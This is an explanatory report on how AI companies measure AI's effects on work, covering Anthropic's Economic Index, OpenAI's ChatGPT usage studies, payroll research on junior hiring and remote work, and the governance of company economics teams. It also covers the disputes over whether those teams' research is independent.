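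Finally, the Index separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user and Claude work through the task together. The label describes only the conversation, so if a translator has Claude write a first draft and then spends two hours improving it elsewhere, the Index still counts the conversation as automation.

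### What the latest editions found

The June 2026 edition covers ordinary chat, Cowork (an agent for office work), Claude Code (an agent for programming) and the API, through which a company's own software calls Claude. In chat and Cowork, 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% personal guidance or similar advice. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They fell sharply on 16 April, and few official surveys could detect such a brief change.

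Anthropic also had Claude rate how much it decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in chat, but a single prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. A new product can therefore raise measured delegation even if the AI hasn't improved, so a rising trend may not reflect progress in capability.

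Headlines about automation also depend on which product is measured. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented the January edition as showing that AI mostly helps people do their jobs. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, augmentation made up 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product, in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. Anthropic's September 2025 edition found much more automation in business use, at 77% of API use. A company that has built Claude into its billing software has already decided which steps don't need a person, while an office worker who chats with Claude can still turn down its advice.

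The June edition contains some evidence for the more reassuring view. Anthropic sorted work conversations into three groups by the pay of the matching occupation. In the highest-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid group, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concluded that the pattern looks more like assistance than replacement, because people stay involved in the most valuable tasks. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but a manager working with Claude may be doing work that two analysts used to do.

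### How people use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 NBER working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, is the largest study of a rival product. It used a random sample of 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of use, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%.

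The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, Robert Hart reported for The Verge. The World Economic Forum's *This month in AI* notes that both kinds of message increased, but non-work messages grew faster. Work's share fell from 47% to 27%, so the number of work messages would rise if total messages grew by more than 74%.

OpenAI now publishes regular updates under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and sorts messages into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants ChatGPT to produce something) and expressing (the user shares views or feelings and wants neither). *From asking to doing* (2026), an August summary of the second quarter, found that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work. Requests involving images and other media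 had grown to 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. Users over 35 were also catching up with younger users, and their share of messages in France and Czechia rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

### Why the two sets of figures don't add up

Anyone who wants to know how the public uses AI would like to combine the two companies' figures. Their categories make this difficult.

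| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Conversations or sessions | Messages |
| Accounts covered | Chat and Cowork, with Claude Code and the API reported separately | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, without company accounts or the coding agent Codex |
| Purpose | Work, personal or coursework | Work or non-work |
| Type of use | Automation or augmentation | Asking, doing or expressing |
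| Kind of work | O*NET tasks, matched to occupations | O*NET work activities, which are broader than tasks |

Counting messages gives more weight to long conversations. Suppose a programmer sends 40 messages in one conversation and nine other people each ask a single question about cooking. Programming is 10% of the conversations but 82% of the messages (40 of 49). This matters in practice because, in Anthropic's data, the same blog post can take 13 messages in one product and one in another.

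OpenAI's category of "doing" also differs from Anthropic's category of "automation". If a user asks for a finished spreadsheet and accepts it, OpenAI would call that doing and Anthropic would call it automation. If the user builds the spreadsheet with the AI over an hour and questions each formula, OpenAI would still call most of it doing, but Anthropic would call it augmentation. OpenAI's finding that doing is more common at work therefore can't confirm or contradict Anthropic's figures on automation.

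Claude may well have a more professional audience than ChatGPT, but the gap between ChatGPT's 73% and Claude's 35% is not a reliable measure of the difference. OpenAI leaves out the accounts that employers pay for, and it acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use.

### Asking the users

Anthropic has also asked Claude users what they think is happening to their jobs, which usage records can't show. In December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned about 81,000 of them. Anthropic began publishing the results in March 2026 and released an analysis of the answers about work in April. The Indian Express' *Software engineers more nervous over AI-driven job loss than teachers* reports that about a fifth of respondents were worried about losing work to AI. The worry was greater among people early in their careers and in occupations where Claude already does many of the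 tasks.

Claude rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how productive each answer suggested the person had become. The average was 5.1, or "substantially more productive", but 42% of respondents gave no clear indication either way. The answers were more informative about who gains. Among senior professionals, 80% said they benefited personally, compared with 60% of early-career workers. A tenth of respondents said that employers or clients now expected more work from them.

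Anthropic launched a regular survey in April 2026, the Economic Index Survey, which it plans to use for monthly signals of how people see AI affecting their work. It can link the answers to each person's use of Claude. The first results cover about 9,700 people:

- More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.
- 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time.
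- More than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%.

People who used Claude in the most automated way were also the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. Anthropic couldn't rule out that enthusiasts both delegate more and worry less, although the result barely changed after accounting for how long each person had used Claude. Another possible explanation is that people who can delegate freely often get to keep the time they save. A freelancer who finishes in half the time can take on another client, while an employee may just be given more work.

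All these respondents chose to use Claude and then chose to answer, and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Women were only 12% of the sample, and computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of American jobs. If 60% of people in those occupations and 20% of everyone else said that AI can do most of their work, the survey would report 32%. Weighting the occupations by their true share of employment would lower that to 22%. Reweighting corrects the mix of occupations, but it can't add the nurse who has never opened Claude, the accountant who uses a rival or, most importantly for a study of job loss, the copywriter who cancelled a subscription after losing the work that paid for it.

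Answers also vary with how close people are to the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares American adults' answers with those of Anthropic's staff on many of the same questions. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters, compared with 59% of staff. Staff may be exaggerating, or they may have better tools and more practice, in which case others will later experience what staff do now. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

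### Why a task's share doesn't reveal jobs lost

Even with a perfect sample of users, counts of conversations would not measure employment. Suppose a country translates 30,000 technical manuals a year. A manual takes a translator ten hours without AI or five with it, and each translator works 2,000 hours a year. At the start, translators do 10,000 manuals with Claude, 10,000 with another company's AI and 10,000 without AI. This takes 200,000 hours, or 100 translators. Each manual done with Claude is one conversation, so translation makes up 10,000 of Claude's 500,000 conversations, or 2%.

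A year later, Claude handles 20,000 manuals out of a million conversations, which is still 2%. At least three different things could have happened.

| | Start | More output | Fewer workers | Change of supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals done with Claude | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Manuals done with another AI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Manuals done by hand | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
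| All manuals | 30,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Translators employed | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Translation's share of Claude use | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic would see the same 20,000 conversations about translating manuals in each of three cases, and would probably classify most of them as automation. In the first case, cheaper translation brings in more orders and nobody loses a job. In the second, customers want no more manuals than before, and a quarter of the translators lose their jobs. In the third, translators have switched to Claude from a competitor, and translation itself hasn't changed. To tell the cases apart, somebody would need the competitor's records as well as employment data.

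A task's share of usage doesn't show how much the task matters. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions of research use in a November 2026 study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

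### What surveys of firms and payroll records add

The Census Bureau asks a broad sample of American firms whether they use AI, so its survey includes the non-users that company records miss. In late 2025, 18% of firms said yes, the figure that Korinek and colleagues drew on. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research that puts use among American workers close to 50%. These figures can both be right, because most firms are small. If one firm with 10,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use it, but 99% of workers are at a firm that does. Employees may also use a chatbot that their firm never bought. The Census survey can't show which workers are affected, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list it among sources that lack either the detail or the precision to study groups such as recent graduates.

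They instead used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed group of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in each group before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

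The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. From a starting level of 100, employment in the exposed group fell to 89, which is 19% below the 110 it would have reached if it had kept pace. This 19% is the study's headline figure, but it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in these occupations lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people. Some users in Anthropic's survey expect junior colleagues to lose their jobs, but the effect may appear mainly as reduced hiring.

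The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. It is larger in occupations where people use AI mainly for automation. Where AI use mainly complements workers, employment was flat or rising. This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, but the measure of automation comes from Anthropic's Index, so the evidence isn't independent of the companies. The main results use the Index's March 2025 edition, which covered only consumer use, where automation is less common than in business use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report results with later editions that include the API.

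Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study describes a pattern and doesn't prove a cause. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and part of it predates ChatGPT. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and include only firms that survived the whole period. Earlier versions of the paper led with an estimate that adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring, but the August 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, says the adjusted estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

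### Could remote work be the cause?

Occupations that are more exposed to AI are often easier to do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two, where 1 would mean that both measures put every occupation in the same order. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. Remote work could itself reduce junior hiring, since new employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet and are harder to supervise. A study that measures only exposure to AI could therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

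Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and suitability for remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations on either measure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, in effect comparing occupations equally suited to remote work but differently exposed to AI, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

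When two measures are this closely related, researchers can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other if they measure the first badly. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and concluded that their measure of AI exposure would have to be implausibly inaccurate for this error to explain their result. Similarly, Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

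Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work and still found a gap. But they tracked the number of young people employed in American firms, while Lambert and Schindler tracked the junior share of new hires in four countries. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and the payroll gap kept growing until at least June 2026. Remote work doesn't easily explain why the decline is concentrated where people use AI for automation. But firms had barely begun to use AI when junior hiring started to fall, so AI is less likely to have caused the early decline. Most likely, remote work explains much of the fall up to 2025, and AI's part is still uncertain but may be growing. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects from AI.

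Both teams mostly had to infer AI use from a person's occupation. The University of Warwick, where Lambert works, published a call for detailed data on which workplaces use AI. AI companies have part of that information in their business accounts, but they have payroll records only for their own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined the company's records of AI use, output and hiring. By August 2026, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, and a smaller share of new technical jobs went to juniors. Payroll data alone could not have connected these changes. But Anthropic has unusually skilled staff with ready access to its own product, and the study had no similar company without AI agents for comparison.

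## How have AI companies organised this research?

The economists who analyse usage records and build scenarios at AI companies work in small, mostly new teams. OpenAI hired its first chief economist in 2024. Anthropic moved its economists into a new research institute in March 2026, and Google DeepMind appointed a director of AGI economics in May 2026. Whether these economists' findings change anything depends partly on whom the teams report to, and the companies have disclosed little about that.

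### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic built the Institute from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, leads the Institute with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and planned to add work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system.

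Anthropic argues for doing this work in-house on the grounds that its staff can see information that only the builders of leading AI systems have. Its study of its own workforce is a good example of research that uses such information. Anthropic also promised that the Institute would report candidly on what it learns.

Anthropic has a separate Public Policy team, which promotes the company's positions on subjects such as export controls and infrastructure, but its work overlaps with the Institute's. In a job notice, Anthropic calls the Institute an "externally-facing function" and asks its analysts to write for the company's leaders as well as the public. One suggested project is to gather experts and draw up options for governments in case GDP growth in rich countries exceeds 10% a year. Clark also gives policy advice based on his economists' work. The economists attached no probabilities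 to their 2030 scenarios, but in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Clark discussed the extreme one and said that policymakers "should get ready to spend".

### What the agenda asks about power

Anthropic published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May 2026. Its four areas are economic diffusion (the spread of AI through firms and countries), threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and AI-driven research and development. Most of its questions are about jobs, security and how AI systems behave, but each area also includes some about power.

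The boldest question is whether AI companies, as an industry and in partnership with government, could control how fast AI spreads in each sector, much as central banks adjust interest rates to slow down or speed up an economy. For example, they might delay selling legal AI agents while paralegals retrain. That would give companies a say in which occupations to protect, a decision that legislatures normally make. An agreement among rivals to hold back a product could also break competition law.

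If AI began to improve itself very quickly, somebody might need the power to slow it down, and one question on the agenda is whether that should be governments or companies. Another is whether a crisis involving AI would need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, perhaps between a company and a state. The agenda also proposes working out how to run a "fire drill" to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. It covers workers' influence over changes to their jobs, the cost of surveillance, and what happens to people's beliefs when much of a population consults the same few models.

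The agenda starts from the assumption that a few companies in a few countries build AI, and covers how other countries can get access to it and profit from it. It leaves out how much political power those companies gain and who should own them. It also includes nothing about voters, parties, elections or lobbying, or about whether governments would still serve citizens whose work they didn't need.

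Anthropic would make a good case study. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic launched the Institute, it was suing 17 federal agencies because the government had classified it as a supply chain risk. Researchers rarely see how a company makes decisions during a dispute with its own government. Institute staff might see this, though the company's lawyers would have good reason to stop them from writing about an open case.

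Anthropic may still address these gaps, as it plans to revise the agenda as it learns more. Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist and one of the Institute's founding hires, leads work on AI and the rule of law that could cover some of the missing questions.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic developed the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust and expects the Institute's work to become an important input to the Trust. The Trust's five members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

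In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put returns first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against profit, but the public has no way to hold them to that purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes Anthropic's attempt to fix this. The company created a special class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust can hold and that lets it elect and remove certain directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

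In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and the company announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the seven-member board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, accepts only with qualifications that this meets the company's promise of a majority by September 2027.

The company's board chose the first trustees. Existing trustees now select new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of an earlier appointment. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair and Nobel laureate in economics, had joined the Trust. The Trust therefore has at least one member well qualified to judge the Institute's economic research.

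The Trust could act on the Institute's findings, but only indirectly. If the Institute found that Claude was eliminating entry-level jobs much faster than new ones appeared, the trustees could raise this with the board and replace the directors they had chosen if those directors ignored it. But Anthropic designed the Trust for extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether managers check new models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them. It doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic cited large-scale economic disruption as one of the harms that justified creating the Trust, yet job losses would probably build up through thousands of ordinary decisions about features, prices and customers. Neither the launch statement nor the agenda gives Institute staff a right to take a finding to the trustees if managers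 object.

Stockholders can also limit the Trust, because its original design lets a large enough supermajority of them change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under that plan, a company made up of the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

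Clark is one of those seven founders. His position probably helps the Institute's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also means that one of the people who control Anthropic is in charge of studying its effects on society.

### Google DeepMind's AGI economist

Google DeepMind was advertising for a senior AI economist in November 2025 and for a Chief AGI Economist in London by January 2026, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). The new economist would set a long-term research agenda on how economies might work after AGI and build simulations of them. Some would be agent-based models, which simulate many people and firms, each following its own rules, to see how the whole economy behaves. They could show, for example, whether a few early owners of AI end up with most of the wealth even if everyone starts with similar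 savings.

Google DeepMind also advertised the role under the title Director AGI Economics and listed "the distribution of power and resources" among its subjects. That subject is closer to political economy than most of the Anthropic Institute's agenda, but a job notice commits a company to much less than a published list of research questions does.

Alex Imas, who argued that people may go on paying for a human's involvement, took the director's post in May 2026. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) relays his announcement on X. Three months later, Hassabis became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind has not made clear whether Imas reports to Kavukcuoglu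 or to someone below him.

DeepMind doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the Anthropic Institute. A single web search for a "DeepMind Institute" found none, though that doesn't rule one out. DeepMind researchers do publish on related subjects. Several of them worked on *Virtual Agent Economies*, the paper that warned of markets too fast for people to oversee.

### OpenAI's economic research team

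OpenAI began this work before it had a chief economist. In March 2022 it published *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models*, which invited outside researchers to help study Codex, its programming model.

Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated the Biden administration's $52 billion semiconductor programme, joined OpenAI as chief economist in 2024. By August 2026 he led roughly a dozen people, including economists, data scientists and former teachers, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set*. They study how AI is affecting jobs, how businesses reorganise around it, and how more advanced systems might affect the economy.

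Chatterji expects his staff to find important problems themselves rather than follow a fixed agenda. This helps the team respond quickly when a topic such as self-improving AI becomes urgent. But it makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a subject is quietly dropped, because they have no published plan to compare with the results.

So far, the team has mainly produced measurements, including the large study of ChatGPT messages and the regular Signals data. In The Indian Express' *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*, Chatterji, speaking at an AI summit in New Delhi, said that his job requires him to stick close to the data. He also pointed out that India has 100 million weekly users. An AI company's chief economist both does research and represents the company in public, and the two roles are hard to separate in an interview like this one.

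OpenAI publishes more speculative work on *Intelligence Age*, an essay platform it launched in August 2026. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski ask whether AI will make companies smaller and whether it will widen pay differences. Both work at OpenAI, and they note that the essay reflects their own views, not the company's. The disclaimer lets staff explore ideas without committing OpenAI to them, although the essay still appears on OpenAI's website. The company also supports outside studies through its Economic Research Exchange, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*.

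### What the companies have disclosed

In this table, "not stated" means that the company's main public descriptions of the work leave the point open.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the work | Jack Clark (the Institute); Peter McCrory (chief economist) | Ronnie Chatterji (chief economist) | Alex Imas (Director of AGI Economics) |
| Whom the head reports to | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
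| Size | About 30 across the Institute at launch | About a dozen in August 2026 | Not stated |
| Access to data | Claude usage and internal company information | ChatGPT usage; other internal access not stated | Not stated; the job notice stresses simulations |
| Right to publish without management's approval | Not stated, though the company promises candid reports | Not stated; some staff essays carry a disclaimer | Not stated, though the work should contribute to a "global conversation" |
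| Outside advisers | Economic Advisory Council; the Trust helped to develop the agenda | Not stated | Not stated |
| Influence on company decisions | The Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" | Not stated | The work "will inform" DeepMind's strategy |

Anthropic has disclosed the most, but its claim that the Institute influences company decisions is hard to check. It gives two examples of how the Institute might do so: persuading the company to share data it would otherwise keep private, and changing how it releases technology. For the second, it cites analyses of cyber threats that fed into Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative. Both examples suit the company's interests. Anthropic has not described a case in which the economists recommended something that cost it money, which would be a better test.

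None of the three companies gives its researchers a stated right to publish a finding that managers dislike. The researchers may have that freedom in practice, but it could depend on who is in charge.

### Academics who have moved

Companies often consult academics before they hire them. In April 2025, Anthropic formed an Economic Advisory Council of eight economists (Anthropic, 2025) and added two more in May. Its members included Tyler Cowen of George Mason University; Silvana Tenreyro, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee; and Pascual Restrepo, who helped develop the theory of automation that Anthropic's scenarios use. The Council advises on what the Economic Index should study. Anthropic didn't give it the power to approve or block research, and didn't say whether it pays the members.

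Anton Korinek was one of the first eight. Less than a year later he joined Anthropic's staff, on leave from the University of Virginia. NPR gives his title as head of transformative AI economic studies. He had also helped to organise the 2025 NBER conference and write its research agenda, so Anthropic now employs one of the people who did most to define the subject.

| Person | Academic or earlier post | Work for an AI company | Known terms |
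|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek | University of Virginia | Leads Anthropic's research on how transformative AI could change the economy | On leave |
| Charles (Chad) Jones | Stanford University | Co-wrote Anthropic's 2030 scenarios | Not stated at the Institute's launch |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Connects Anthropic's economics to the training of its models | Not stated |
| Matt Botvinick | Google DeepMind and Princeton, then Yale Law School | Leads Anthropic's work on AI and the rule of law | Not stated whether he keeps his Yale fellowship |
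| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Stanford University | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer | On leave from Stanford Law School |
| Ronnie Chatterji | Duke University | OpenAI's chief economist | Still a Duke professor in 2026 |
| Alex Imas | University of Chicago | Directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind | Also at Chicago; terms not stated |

A researcher on leave risks less by disagreeing with the company because they have a job to return to. How much this helps depends on their contract, for example on whether a professor may publish work based on company data after returning to university. None of the announcements covers these terms.

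Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust who might want to work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares. Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and took over a Stanford research centre in July. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reports that he left the centre in August to run Anthropic's policy work and government relations, and stepped down from the Trust. About seven months after he began helping to oversee the company's managers, he became one of them. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a required waiting period between the two roles would reduce the conflict of interest.

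### Can a company steer AI towards assisting workers?

Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that innovation can be steered, for example towards tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. Governments can try to steer innovation with taxes and research grants. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants to find out whether an AI company can too.

At a Harvard forum on 23 September 2026, McCrory said his team would test whether Anthropic can "operationalize directed technical change", but he didn't know whether this was possible (*Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). The test is part of a wider effort to help the company see where its commercial interests conflict with the public benefit.

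The two could conflict. Suppose, for example, that a firm employs 100 customer service agents at $50,000 each. One AI product answers 60% of queries without an agent, so the firm needs only 40 agents and saves $3 million a year. Another product drafts replies for the agents, which lets each handle 25% more queries. If the number of queries stays the same, the firm needs 80 agents and saves $1 million a year. An AI company can charge at most what its product saves the customer, so selling only the second product could cost it up to $2 million a year for each customer of this size.

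Even the product that assists workers eliminates 20 jobs in this example, unless the number of queries grows by a quarter. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who moderated the forum, raised a similar problem when he asked whether AI taking over his research assistant's work would be augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, because Furman would get more done and the assistant would lose their job. A company that wants to steer its technology must therefore decide which workers it is trying to help.

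McCrory also noted that there is no occupation in which Claude has automated every task. This is limited reassurance, because the 60 agents in the example lose their jobs even though their occupation survives. He expects AI to widen inequality between workers because its adopters tend to be higher earners.

Anthropic has some influence over how people use its systems. People delegate more in Claude Code than in ordinary chat, so product design probably matters, although people who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code. Hitzig's job is to connect economics to model training, and Anthropic could also use that work to influence how people use Claude, for example by training it to ask for a worker's judgement at important points.

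Competition limits what one company can achieve. If Anthropic sold only the product that assists agents, a rival could sell the one that replaces them. Anthropic would lose the customer, and the agents would still lose their jobs. Steering is more likely to work if the product that assists workers is also better value, or if governments change the incentives for every supplier. McCrory seems to accept part of this, since he said his team's research should help society make choices that Anthropic shouldn't make alone.

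The Harvard Crimson's account does not explain how the test would work. Anthropic could offer randomly chosen business customers a version of Claude that leaves more decisions to their staff, and then compare their hiring and pay with those of other customers a year later. Both groups would need to share their staffing records with Anthropic.

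## Does working for an AI company change what gets published?

Economists at AI companies have no guaranteed right to publish what they find, and outsiders seldom learn about a study that a company holds back. The direct evidence on how often this happens comes from a few people who left OpenAI or Google and from unnamed sources. Medicine has much better evidence because researchers have compared thousands of company-funded trials with independent ones. That evidence suggests that company research on AI probably favors the companies, but nobody has measured by how much.

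### How an employer can influence research

A company's influence starts with which questions its researchers study. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), a Brazilian article that draws on *The Economist*, reports that company researchers tend to spend less time on large social questions and more on narrow ones, such as how to design advertising auctions.

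A company's control over data can limit even the studies it publishes. In August 2026 OpenAI released a report on how businesses use ChatGPT, which found no meaningful link between a firm's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff used the product. But *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the revenue figures dated from before the staff began using ChatGPT. The comparison therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raised any firm's revenue, which is what most customers want to know. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI lacked later figures or left them out.

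Managers can also block a finished study or delay it. If a legislature votes in June on help for displaced workers, a study of layoffs published in September comes too late to affect the vote. Editing can change a study's message without changing its data. "A quarter of junior posts disappeared" and "three-quarters of junior posts survived" describe the same result, and a company that sells automation has reason to prefer the second.

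An AI company may not need to overrule its economists if it hires people who already agree with it. Exame cites a survey by Basil Halperin and colleagues that considered a future in which AI progresses very fast and rivals or beats the brightest people by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median academic economist expected the American economy to grow by about 4% a year in 2050, compared with 5.3% for AI researchers. A company that recruits economists who take its technology seriously will probably get more of those who expect large effects. They can publish what they believe, and they may be right, but their views don't represent those of the profession.

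Finally, researchers can censor themselves. Someone who expects a manager to reject a paper on job losses may write about something else.

Outsiders are more likely to hear that a company blocked a study than that it influenced research in other ways, because several people know the study exists and one of them may talk. Nobody can leak a study that no one started, or the views of an economist the company never hired. A lack of leaks is therefore weak evidence that researchers are free from company influence.

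### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. Four unnamed sources told WIRED that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*).

One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter. He left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

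Other outlets made his complaint sound stronger. Landymore wrote that the team was acting like its employer's "propaganda arm", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* said it was "pretty much functioning" as the advocacy arm. The tension he described is a milder charge, because a team can feel pulled towards advocacy and still do honest work.

Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff on Slack that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research on them. He argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world and so is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". Asking a company to help fix the problems it causes is reasonable. But if managers make this a condition for publishing, the public will hear last about the problems the company can't fix.

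OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Both accounts could be true, because a team can publish more research overall while releasing fewer of its unwelcome findings.

WIRED also reported that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control under President Clinton. If so, the executive who oversees the economists is also responsible for how governments see the company. An economist who used to work with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company increasingly published work that made its own technology look good.

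| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team and joined METR | His staff page at METR | Documented |
| Kwon told staff that OpenAI should take responsibility for outcomes | WIRED saw the message | Documented |
| Cunningham warned of a "de facto advocacy arm" | Sources described the message to WIRED | Reported second-hand |
| Another member of the team left for similar reasons | Unnamed sources | Alleged |
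| OpenAI became reluctant to publish on economic harms | Unnamed sources | Alleged, and OpenAI denies it |

One of the team's own papers, a large study of ChatGPT use released in the month Cunningham left, complicates the accusation. Landymore called the study "suspiciously glowing", but Cunningham lists himself as a co-author. Another co-author, David Deming, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results were "not a very good story" for people who predict huge productivity gains, although OpenAI presented the study as proof of economic value.

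### What has happened since

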